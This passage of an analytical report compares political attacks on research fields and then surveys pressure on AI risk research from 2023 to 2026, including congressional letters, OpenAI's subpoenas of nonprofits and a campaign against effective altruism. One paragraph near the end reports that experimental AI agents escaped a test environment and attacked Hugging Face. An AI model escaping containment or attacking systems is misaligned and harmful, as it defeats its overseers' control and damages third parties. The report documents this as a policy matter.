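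Courts have protected researchers and their records better than their funding. The Virginia ruling of 2014 kept Mann's emails private. Injunctions have restored some NIH grants since 2025, but Ronald Hutchinson never got his grants back after winning at the Supreme Court, and gun researchers regained their funding without a favourable ruling. Unfavourable rulings can also do less harm than researchers fear. The 1998 judgment against the EPA's report seems to have done little to slow smoking bans.

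What officials and applicants expected to happen next affected a field's losses more than the wording of any restriction. The Coburn amendment covered one NSF program and allowed exceptions, and political science suffered little measured loss. The Dickey Amendment was also narrow but did more damage, and sex researchers dropped studies after 2003 with no restriction in place.

The original rider was also narrow in that it applied to only one agency, which left the National Institute of Justice free to continue funding gun research. But the institute funded different research from the health agencies. In Lin and colleagues' data for 1985–2022, only 4 of the 60 papers it supported dealt with suicide, compared with 57 per cent of those funded by health agencies. None of the 60 was an experiment. Suicides account for more than half of American gun deaths, so a restriction on health agencies affected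 research on the larger part of the problem, even though criminologists could still get grants.

### Evidence and exposed documents

Good evidence protected particular findings. By the end of the 1990s, the case against secondhand smoke no longer depended on the EPA's US estimate. The "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures also broadly held up when other teams used other methods.

Evidence has been much less useful for defending budgets and institutions. Climate scientists have more independent evidence now than they had in 2005, yet the government has gone from asking for their emails to dismissing the scientists working on its own climate assessment. Later studies mostly agreed with Arthur Kellermann that guns at home raise the risk of homicide, but CDC funding for gun research did not return for another two decades. In political science, no finding was in dispute. Coburn objected to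 paying for the subject, so more data would not have answered him.

The tobacco companies' files did more damage to an attacker than any other disclosure in these cases, and they helped the Justice Department win its case against the industry. A similar disclosure came in 2015, when journalists published old papers showing that Exxon's scientists had warned the company about global warming. Cities and states have used those papers in lawsuits, but the attacks on climate research have continued.

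One likely reason is that no court has yet ruled against the oil companies as one did against the tobacco industry. Another is that many attacks on climate science come from elected politicians, who have always been open about their aims, as were William Proxmire, Toomey and the NRA. Internal files are most damaging to an attacker who claims to be a neutral critic, and few of the others made that claim.

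### Why some attacks last longer

Two ideas from political science help explain the cases that the usual explanations do not. Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1960s that the best guide to this year's budget is last year's, because legislators have time to fight only over the changes. Until 2019 this habit worked against gun research, since Congress renewed the rider each year and anyone who wanted new money had to win a fight. Since then it has helped the field keep its $25 million, which has survived a hostile House bill but has not grown. The Biden administration asked for another $22.5 million for the CDC in 2024, but The Trace reported that the request failed.

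Coburn's rider does not fit this pattern, because Congress never copied it. The second idea helps explain why. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz wrote in 1984 that Congress seldom monitors agencies itself, and instead waits for interest groups to raise a "fire alarm" before it responds. The NRA was always ready to raise one about gun research. No comparable group had a stake in denying political scientists NSF money, and Coburn, who had pushed the issue largely on his own, left the Senate a year after his rider lapsed.

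This suggests that a field's recovery depends partly on who will still be attacking it in ten years. A lobby with members and a budget can keep up an attack through several Congresses, after a senator might have lost interest or retired. A lasting opponent isn't sure to win, though. The tobacco industry had more money and patience than any other attacker discussed here, and it eventually lost the argument about secondhand smoke.

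### Losses that new money does not replace

Funding that returns after 20 years cannot bring back people who chose another career. *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, by Douglas Wiebe, traces who entered gun research and who trained them. It counts as founders those who first published on guns as lead author without an established gun researcher as senior author. There were 14 founders by 1990. Another 17 entered in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s, for a total of 79 by 2020. By this count, people kept entering the field during the freeze, but entry stopped growing for a decade.

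The true loss may be larger, because Wiebe began with prominent researchers he knew of and worked outward through their co-authors, which tends to miss anyone who published once and left. He also found that only 35 per cent of the researchers whom founders had brought in went on to bring in someone else. Some of the others have not had time yet, but a field where most recruits bring in no one has few people to train the students that new grants can now support.

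Kempner found no clear difference in tenure or seniority between researchers who censored themselves after 2003 and those the attack emboldened, though her sample was small enough to have missed one. A secure salary would not have removed a tenured epidemiologist's reason to be careful, because she would still have needed grants to pay her staff.

Sociologists of science such as Kempner use the term "undone science" for questions that go unfunded or ignored although people want the answers. They point out that every researcher shapes her plans to suit her funders, so it is hard to tell ordinary grant-writing from self-censorship. Gun policy is a fairly clear example of the harm. Chien and colleagues cite a 2005 systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether firearm laws worked. The effect of a law is hard to isolate even with a large budget, so the freeze only partly explains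 the lack of evidence. But legislators on both sides spent the next 15 years arguing about laws that few people had the money to evaluate.

Data that nobody collected are the hardest loss to repair. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization*, a study of what firearm researchers need, quotes a judgement that the freeze left their data "disordered and highly segmented" and suitable mainly for narrow studies. New grants can fund work to combine old records, but they cannot replace the interviews that the cancelled surveys would have held with adults in 1991 about their sex lives that year.

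Studies that follow the same people for years are especially easy to ruin. In a recent case outside the six fields, CBS News' *Scientists are fighting for their halted funds* reports that the NIH stopped a study of Alzheimer's risk among Black residents of Pittsburgh in its fifth and final year, after spending more than $8 million. Participants had taken memory tests for years and may never learn the results. The researchers think residents will be slower to trust the next research team, which would make the study harder to repeat even if the funding were restored.

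Attacks may also change how researchers write about the questions they do study. In the Association for Psychological Science article, Lewandowsky, Mann and their co-authors cite work suggesting that pressure from opponents has affected the direction of climate research and the way scientists communicate it. They also say they identified seven journal editors in two disciplines whom outsiders had tried to bully over papers the outsiders disliked. All five co-authors were targets themselves and did not name the editors, so their claim needs independent checking. If it is right, researchers in a field could keep their funding, staff and output and still understate what they know.

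### How much six cases can support

All six cases are American, and all are famous. Choosing famous cases biases the sample. A small specialty that lost its only grant and disappeared would not be in the table, because it would have no survivors to tell its story, and this omission makes research look more resilient than it is. The table would also leave out an attack that failed so quickly that everyone forgot it, which makes attacks look more effective than they are.

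The six cases are also not fully independent, because some of the same people took part in more than one. Steven Milloy attacked research on secondhand smoke and on climate. Lamar Smith went after NSF grants, the EPA's health studies and NOAA's temperature record. Jeff Flake questioned sex research before he tried to defund political science. They could apply what they learned in one campaign to the next, which partly explains why the cases are similar.

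The supposed causes of gun research's recovery came close together. The Parkland shooting, Azar's statement, a $20 million gift from Arnold Ventures and a new House majority all fell between February 2018 and December 2019. Researchers who had stayed in the field were also ready to apply for grants. There is no way to test whether the field would have recovered without the shooting or the election.

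A rough check is to remove each case in turn and see which conclusions still have support. Sex research, gun research and the 1950s survey all support the conclusion that officials and researchers will give up lawful work without a ban, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. The conclusion that an agency's willingness to resist pressure matters also has support from several cases. The NIH postponed a highly rated sex study in 1991 but defended similar work in 2003, and the National Cancer Institute kept funding Stanton Glantz while the CDC gave way on gun research. The distinction between a field's funding, survival and influence also holds when any one field is removed.

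The evidence mostly supports the finding that no single cause is enough to bring a field back. Every proposed cause has a counterexample outside gun research, but for the exposure of an attacker's documents, the only good one is climate science. Without that case, a reader could reasonably believe that publishing such documents always brings a field back, though the only evidence would be from the tobacco industry.

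Other conclusions depend almost entirely on gun research. It is the only field with a measured gap in a generation of researchers, the main example of foundations supporting a field through a funding freeze, and the only case in which a shocking event and an election came just before the money returned. The gun lobby has been unusually powerful in American politics, and if that makes the case exceptional, all of these conclusions are weaker.

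## How misinformation research resembles and differs from the earlier targets

Misinformation researchers have faced nearly every tactic used in the six earlier cases, most of them within three years. But some of the similarities are weaker than they appear, and a few of the differences matter a great deal for the field's future.

### Emails, funders and quotations

In letters sent in 2023, Jim Jordan asked universities for messages going back to January 2015, much as Joe Barton had asked Michael Mann for the data behind everything he had published. *The disinformation playbook*, an article on how companies interfere with science, lists abusing subpoenas and open records requests as a standard way to harass scientists. Monsanto, which made the weedkiller glyphosate, sent records requests aimed at independent scientists after they helped a World Health Organization agency classify glyphosate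 as a probable carcinogen in 2015.

Nobody needed Mann's emails to check his graph, or those scientists' emails to find out whether glyphosate causes cancer. The charge against the Election Integrity Partnership, however, was about correspondence. If federal officials used the group to get lawful posts removed, the evidence would be in the messages between officials, researchers and platforms. Jordan therefore had a better reason to ask for emails than Barton or Ken Cuccinelli did, but that reason didn't justify asking for eight years of them.

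Attacks on funding are a closer match. The Reece Committee treated foundation grants as evidence of a network, and people in tobacco control still face attacks on their funding. In *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, a 2023 interview study, they describe newspaper articles that made false claims about who paid them. Critics of misinformation research are right that the NSF paid for some of it. But the grant that Stanford and the University of Washington shared dates from 2021, so it can't have paid for the partnership's reports on posts about the 2020 election.

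Opponents of climate science quoted the phrase "hide the decline" from a scientist's email, and opponents of misinformation research also had an email to quote. Fox News reported that the House Judiciary Committee had a July 2020 email in which a director at the Atlantic Council wrote that colleagues had set up the Election Integrity Partnership "at the request of DHS/CISA", meaning the Department of Homeland Security and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The partnership says the idea came from Stanford students who were interning at the agency. Both versions could be true. CISA was part of the Trump administration at the time, which makes a plot against Trump's supporters less likely, though officials can act without a president's approval.

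Readers can at least check the quotations from this case, because the House Judiciary Committee's publications include the partnership's ticket data, its log of the posts it examined. Whoever released the East Anglia emails provided no comparable record of what the scientists had done.

### Grants and universities

By late May 2025 the NSF had ended more than 1,400 grants, including scores for work on online content, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025), a New York Times report. Some of the online-content grants had little to do with policing what Americans write. AllSides, which excerpts news from across the political spectrum, mentions research on evading censors in China, a tool to detect AI-made videos, and a study of malign actors who pose as ordinary users.

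Indicator, a publication about online deception, asked researchers what funding they had lost. About a fifth replied, and their terminated grants still had roughly $7.5 million that the NSF could take back. Indicator multiplied this by four or five to account for those who had not replied, and estimated a total loss of around $30 million. That is probably too high, because people who had lost a grant had more reason to reply. Even $7.5 million is nearly three times what the CDC spent on gun research each year before 1996, although the NSF money would have been spread over more than one year.

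Joanna Kempner learned about self-censorship from researchers. In *The Future of Online Misinformation Research*, Wen-Ying Sylvia Chou (2026) describes it from inside the National Cancer Institute, where she oversaw hundreds of projects on social media and digital health until she resigned in January 2026. She writes that officials paused projects, deleted words and advised researchers to "clean up" their applications, and that she took part. The first grant she saw terminated had "misinformation" in its title and was for an intervention to make people less vulnerable to falsehoods.

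Chou also recalls that NIH leaders cancelled communication research in 2023 because they feared that someone would call it controversial. Joe Biden was president then, so they were not following orders from a hostile White House. Chou is a committed defender of the field, but her account is more credible because she describes her own part in the censorship.

Universities have responded as inconsistently as they did in the earlier cases. Stanford wound down its observatory, while the University of Washington kept its centre open. Stanford is far richer and, as a private university, does not have to answer public records requests, so neither a lack of money nor legal exposure explains why it was the one to retreat.

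### A disputed central term

Misinformation researchers have a less settled object of study than researchers in the earlier fields did, as some of them acknowledge. The tobacco industry disputed whether smokers' wives were more likely to get lung cancer, but everyone agreed on what lung cancer was. Climate scientists and their critics also agreed on what temperature was.

Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad (2024), in *The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation*, argue that the field has no reliable way to establish that the claims it studies are false. Definitions of misinformation range from claims that are "unambiguously false" to claims that are true but misleading. Researchers often leave the decision to fact-checkers, who sometimes disagree with each other. If researchers pick claims they object to, a finding that some trait predicts belief in misinformation may show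 only that it predicts belief in ideas they dislike. The philosopher Eric Winsberg, in *Misinformation Mistakes*, makes the related complaint that people lump together claims with very different evidence behind them and accept or reject them all.

These objections damage some studies much more than others. A post that gives the wrong date for an election is false by anyone's standard, and a psychologist can test whether people recognise a rhetorical trick without judging whether any political claim is true. Studies of which party believes more falsehoods are the most vulnerable, because the answer depends on which falsehoods the researchers chose. Uscinski and his co-authors suggest more modest labels, such as "disputed by fact-checkers", which would do the field little harm. An NSF grant supported their article, so some of the public money that politicians complained about paid for criticism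 of the field.

The dispute makes misinformation research harder to defend in public. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) set out a consensus for the American Psychological Association but acknowledge that significant questions remain, including how far misinformation changes what people do. The EPA had a rough estimate of deaths from secondhand smoke, but nobody can offer even a rough equivalent for misinformation.

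### Data that companies can withdraw

Someone who studies rumours on Facebook needs Meta's permission, or at least its tolerance, whereas a climate scientist who loses access to one set of tree rings can usually drill more trees. In 2023 Twitter ended free access to its data and set prices that few universities could afford. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts. Its replacement requires an application. The study of 208 million Facebook users was possible only because Meta cooperated, and Meta could refuse to take part in future studies.

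Social media companies hold the only complete record of much of what happens on their platforms, so misinformation researchers depend on them for complete data. Gun researchers have a milder version of this problem. Since 2003, Congress has restricted the release of federal data on guns traced from crimes, but researchers could still use death certificates and police records.

The most promising remedy is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give researchers access to data. In December 2025, regulators fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. Later that month, the State Department imposed its visa bans on five Europeans, including a former EU commissioner, according to CNA's *Lawsuit challenges US policy barring visas for social media researchers*. American researchers may therefore come to depend on a law that their own government is fighting,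 a problem that new grants would not solve.

### Agencies on the attacking side

The NIH director defended every listed grant in 2004, and NOAA refused to give Lamar Smith its scientists' emails. Misinformation researchers lack this protection because the agencies themselves now end their grants and threaten their visas. Health secretary Louis Sullivan set a precedent when he cancelled the survey of teenagers in 1991, but he stopped particular surveys and did not threaten to deport anyone for conducting them.

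The NSF's April 2025 announcement had two parts, both reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *‘Misinformation’ Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding*. The agency would not prioritise proposals that "engage in or facilitate any conduct" that unconstitutionally restricts Americans' speech, and it would not support "research with the goal of combating" misinformation. Few people could object to the first rule, which concerns what researchers do. The second excludes a subject, including laboratory experiments that never affect anyone's posts.

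### Is it an attack on science?

Critics have a good case that this description is wrong. Reporting a post is not research, even when a professor does it. Barton's inquiry was about a published graph, and Arthur Kellermann did not report gun owners to anyone. Members of the Election Integrity Partnership, however, reported other people's posts to the companies that could delete them. They also recommended what the companies should do, according to the House report quoted in The Daily Signal's *Collusion?*.

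The committee's press release, reprinted in The Highland County Press as *New report details how Feds partnered with universities to censor Americans' speech*, alleged that two government agencies had helped create the partnership in order to censor speech. In a dissent cited by the Louisiana Attorney General, three Supreme Court justices also took the broader charge against the government seriously, describing a "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" by high-ranking officials. Critics could say that if the justices were right, Congress had a duty to investigate everyone involved, and that nobody has a right to public money for such work.

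This argument is strong against the partnership's reporting of posts, but weak against most of what the government has punished since. Even the reporting looks less like censorship when examined closely, because platforms ignored most of the links the partnership sent them, which companies following orders would not have done. By the partnership's own count, platforms acted on 35 per cent of the links, usually by adding a label, and removed 13 per cent.

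In March 2026 the Justice Department settled the lawsuit that Missouri and Louisiana had brought against the Biden administration. According to the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*, the settlement bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening platforms with punishment to make them remove protected speech. The parties also agreed that calling speech "misinformation" does not take away its constitutional protection. Both terms support the critics, although the news aggregator Particle News reports that the government admitted no wrongdoing.

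The decree still lets officials give companies information that the companies "are free to use as they wish". If a federal agency may do that, private researchers presumably may too.

Only some of the government's actions are therefore attacks on science. Cancelling a grant for detecting AI-made videos is one, because the researchers lost their funding over their subject and nobody had accused them of reporting a post. An inquiry into the partnership's dealings with CISA is not in itself an attack on science.

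### Telling oversight from targeting

Almost anyone under criticism can claim to be a target. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, the epidemiologist James Enstrom compared his critics' tactics with Soviet pseudoscience. His study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, had found little harm from secondhand smoke. The editor who published him had asked for cases of organised interests abusing epidemiology. In his commentary, *Warning*, the editor reports that every previously unpublished story he received was a complaint about anti-tobacco activists. A fair test of such claims therefore has to work for people who disagree about which side has the science right.

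Four questions, applied in the table to Barton's and Jordan's letters, cover most cases. They set a stricter standard than the law, which requires only that a congressional subpoena have a valid legislative purpose. Courts usually interpret that requirement broadly.

| Question | Barton's letters to Mann's team (2005) | Jordan's demands on content moderation (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the demand state a legal question? | No, only a dispute about a graph and a general power of oversight | Yes, whether officials coerced or colluded with companies to suppress lawful speech |
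| Does it treat viewpoints equally? | No, Barton made no similar demand of Mann's critics | Mostly no, since the researchers he pursued were on one side of the argument |
| Is it proportionate to the question? | No, it covered all their funding and the data for all their papers | Partly; contacts with officials were relevant, but many contacts with companies alone were not |
| Does the remedy address misconduct, not a topic? | No remedy followed | No, the subcommittee counted the end of university "disinformation" research as a win |

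Jordan does better than Barton on the first question, because he was investigating a possible violation of the Constitution. The second is less clear-cut than it looks. His letters covered Trump's first term, so he could have found pressure from that White House too. A former Twitter employee testified in February 2023 that the White House had asked the company in 2019 to remove a tweet insulting Trump. But Jordan did not make such pressure a comparable part of his inquiry.

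His argument fails most clearly on the remedy. A committee that believed officials had coerced companies could have written a law to restrain officials. The consent decree does roughly this for three agencies without limiting research.

Democrats have also targeted academics for their views. In February 2015 Raúl Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, asked seven universities for information about the funding of academics who had questioned mainstream views on climate science or policy, and for those academics' communications about testimony to Congress. He soon conceded that asking for the communications had been an overreach.

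The language of the test can also be abused. News From The States' *Democrats plan investigations of Trump* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Justice Department invoked "legitimate legislative purpose" in letters to leading Democrats who planned to investigate the president, and raised the possibility of prosecuting them. People under investigation should not decide whether the inquiry is legitimate.

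### Prospects of recovery

The table gives the state of the main causes of recovery in late 2026.

| Cause | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Friendlier majority in Congress | Present from January 2027 | Democrats won both chambers |
| Agency willing to defend the field | Absent | The NSF and the NIH have ended grants themselves |
| Ally with power in the hostile party | Absent so far | No Republican has done what Sherwood Boehlert did for Mann |
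| Protection from courts | Partly present | The visa policy is suspended, and some University of California researchers regained NSF grants |
| Outside money | Unknown | Foundations still support some work, but there is no reliable total |
| Specialists ready to return | Unknown | There is no good count of who has left or who never entered |
| Opponents losing interest | Unknown | Jordan will lose his chairmanship, but the campaign no longer depends on him |

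The election gives misinformation research only limited help. Trump keeps his veto, but the two parties still have to agree on the 12 yearly spending bills, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Democrats could use those negotiations to ask for money that an agency must spend on misinformation research, as gun researchers got for their field in 2019. Misinformation research has never had its own line in the budget, so Democrats would have to create one and put it ahead of many other priorities.

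Officials could still delay the money, or fund fewer people by paying for several years of a grant at once, as the NIH has done. Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute, found that at one point in early 2026 the agency had made about 2,300 new grants, roughly half as many as a year before, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026).

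The courts have helped researchers more with visas than with grants. In November, after months of argument between the researchers and the government, Judge James Boasberg granted the researchers' request to confirm that his stay covered a disputed paragraph, according to the docket on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. The case has also brought the field a valuable ally, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that has long opposed government censorship. In a brief that Bhatti and Muchhal describe, it argued that outside researchers act as watchdogs over how platforms apply their rules. That work can help conservatives whose posts a platform removed by mistake, and it might in time win the field some Republican support.

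Unless this administration changes its policy, the agencies are unlikely to defend the field again before a new president takes office in January 2029. A successor could reverse most of the restrictions quickly, because Trump imposed them without Congress and there is no rider like Jay Dickey's for Congress to renew each year. But by then nearly four years will have passed since the NSF ended the grants, and many students who would have trained on them will have finished doctorates in other subjects.

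## Political pressure on AI risk research from 2023 to 2026

AI risk research is the study of severe harms from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. Technical groups such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, while policy groups propose rules for the companies that build them. AI risk researchers have so far faced mostly accusations and calls for investigations, whereas misinformation researchers faced years of accusations and subpoenas, then lost grants and visas. No official cancelled an outside researcher's grant or visa in the cases below.

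| Date | Event | Kind of pressure | Research body named |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | House science committee questions planned AI safety grants | Inquiry | None, though a footnote cites a RAND report |
| November 2024 | Senator Cruz asks for a foreign-agent investigation | Request for an inquiry | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| June 2025 | Commerce Department renames the US AI Safety Institute | Reorganisation | The institute itself |
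| From August 2025 | OpenAI subpoenas at least seven nonprofits | Private legal demand | Mostly advocacy groups |
| July 2026 | Six House members ask about foreign-linked AI advocacy | Request for an inquiry | None |
| September 2026 | Officials attack effective altruism | Rhetoric | METR, by some social media accounts |

### The science committee and RAND

In December 2023 six leaders of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). President Biden had just told NIST, a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, to set up the US AI Safety Institute. NIST staff had informed the committee that they planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition.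 They then did not mention the plan at a public meeting or in a briefing for congressional staff.

The letter said that outside AI safety groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". It did not name the two groups, but Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two unnamed sources who identified one as the RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes, had given RAND over $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological risks as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST answered that it was looking at ways to hold a competition and had not made any decisions.

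This was ordinary oversight. The members wanted NIST to hold a competition and apply normal scientific standards, much as scientists had asked Congress to do since William Proxmire's time. Two months later, three of the six signers, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren, joined a request for another $10 million for the institute (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Their request makes it unlikely that they wanted to stop the research.

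### Two letters to the Justice Department

In November 2024, a month after he published his report on NSF grants, Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations were breaking the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register and disclose it. Cruz's main example was the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) quotes his reasons, which were that the Centre's leaders lived in Britain, its American branch had only a "virtual office", and its staff had lobbied in Washington.

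Those facts raise a fair question about disclosure, because the act's exemption for academic work does not cover attempts to influence policy. But Cruz also criticised the Centre for answering federal requests for comment and speaking at a forum run by senators. He complained that it "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it counted unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. The risks an organisation emphasises have no bearing on whether it is a foreign agent, so this letter comes much closer to political targeting than the science committee's did. Cruz sent the letter to Merrick Garland, who had two months left as attorney general.

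The July 2026 letter has a similar subject but different targets. Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans asked the acting attorney general to investigate foreign-linked groups that try to influence American AI policy. The letter relies heavily on two reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute (Office of Rep. Lance Gooden, 2026). It names no AI risk research body, but it does name Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai who funds left-wing groups, and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which it accuses of campaigning against the American AI supply chain.

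In one broad request, however, the congressmen asked whether "any organizations" engaged in lobbying or public advocacy on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Many AI policy researchers write about export controls, so an aggressive official could apply that request to them. The related inquiry in the House has remained focused on Singham. Zhang (2026) reports in *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas* that the Ways and Means Committee threatened in October to question 21 people at three nonprofits linked to him. One of them, Tricontinental, calls itself an institute for social research, but none of the three is an AI research group.

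### The AI Safety Institute loses its name and its voice

Staff at the AI Safety Institute were expecting dismissals soon after Trump returned to office, according to Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that national security had long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". Republicans had also accused misinformation research of censorship, but the word is a poor description of testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

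The center kept that work. The same statement told it to test AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to make voluntary agreements with developers. The statement did not mention loss of human control, though the words "such as" allowed for other risks. Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness.

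For about a year MacKenzie's reading looked reasonable, but it is harder to defend now. The center has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The center has also changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

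Critics fear that the White House could alter or bury the center's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money. It needs more, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped. Vacancies and the small budget may explain part of this, but without the reports, outsiders cannot tell whether the government has found a problem.

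### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI put more legal pressure on AI safety advocates than the government did. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI, was suing it, and the company used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Several of them had opposed its plan to restructure.

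*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home one evening in August 2025 with two subpoenas from OpenAI, one for Calvin and one for Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, where he is general counsel. Calvin wrote that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #15* reproduces his account. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of a watchdog called The Midas Project, received his subpoena on 19 August.

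Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the lawsuit, that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. The question about Musk's money was relevant to the case, but OpenAI could have answered it with a list of donors. Calvin's messages about a state bill would have shown OpenAI much more about how its opponents planned to regulate it than about who was paying him.

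*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports Johnston's claim that insurers refused to cover his group because of press coverage of the subpoena. His account is the only evidence for this, but a one-person organisation would struggle without insurance. R.J. Reynolds had similarly used a lawsuit to demand Paul Fischer's records on the children in his cigarette study. The comparison is loose, because Fischer was a scientist and most of OpenAI's targets were advocates.

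### What effective altruism is

In September 2026 officials turned against effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices to save lives in distant countries. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which compares charities by how much good they do. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity.

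Effective altruism focuses mainly on global poverty, factory farming and global catastrophes, including those AI might cause. Many effective altruists came to believe that preventing human extinction matters enormously because of all the people who might live later. Some took jobs in AI companies, and others founded research groups. According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and has funded AI safety for years.

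Effective altruism also has some political liabilities. Its best-known donor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years for fraud. In a 2024 survey, 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, about 69 per cent were men, and the average age was 32 (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

### The campaign of September 2026

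The campaign followed a summer of bad news for the AI industry. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down.

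Trump called the fear of AI "a hoax". The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump AI czar who still advises him, said that organisations linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. His phrase resembles the "Censorship Industrial Complex" of the 2023 hearing on misinformation research. Both phrases imply that researchers, donors and campaigners are running a single business.

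A memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House the following week, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families", a reference to some members' interest in animal suffering. The memo listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the builders of the movement's network. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety.

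Amodei has close ties to EA. Karnofsky, his former roommate, is married to Daniela and works at Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company. But the people who started GiveWell and the giving pledge have a much better claim to be the movement's founders, and both Amodeis say they are not effective altruists. The memo also mentioned abortion and veganism without connecting either to Amodei.

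The campaign's focus on Amodei helps AI risk researchers in one way, because he can defend himself far better than a nonprofit with a dozen employees can. But it may also lead people who distrust AI companies to see independent research as an extension of Anthropic.

### Donors, capture and expertise

The critics' best argument is about money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, traced similar links for METR, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards. Encode and Guidelight had helped organise an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow down automated AI development. The Review concluded that effective altruists had planned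 the summer's events to win support for a slowdown.

The money is concentrated, and when a few donors fund both the researchers and the campaigners, they can influence which risks get attention. The Reece Committee said much the same about foundations in the 1950s. Stan's article points to a less familiar problem. If the next wave of donations depends on AI companies listing their shares, the groups that inspect those companies will be funded by fortunes made from them. That would give researchers a reason to be lenient with the companies, whereas Sacks accuses researchers of exaggerating the danger.

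The Review's evidence of a plot is much weaker. It reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that Calvin was among the first to share the post. This suggests that Coxon prepared his announcement and told a few people beforehand, as many whistleblowers do. Much of the rest is old forum accounts, shared flats and former partners. The Review finds no error in the 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had disclosed the attack itself, although it had every reason to play it down.

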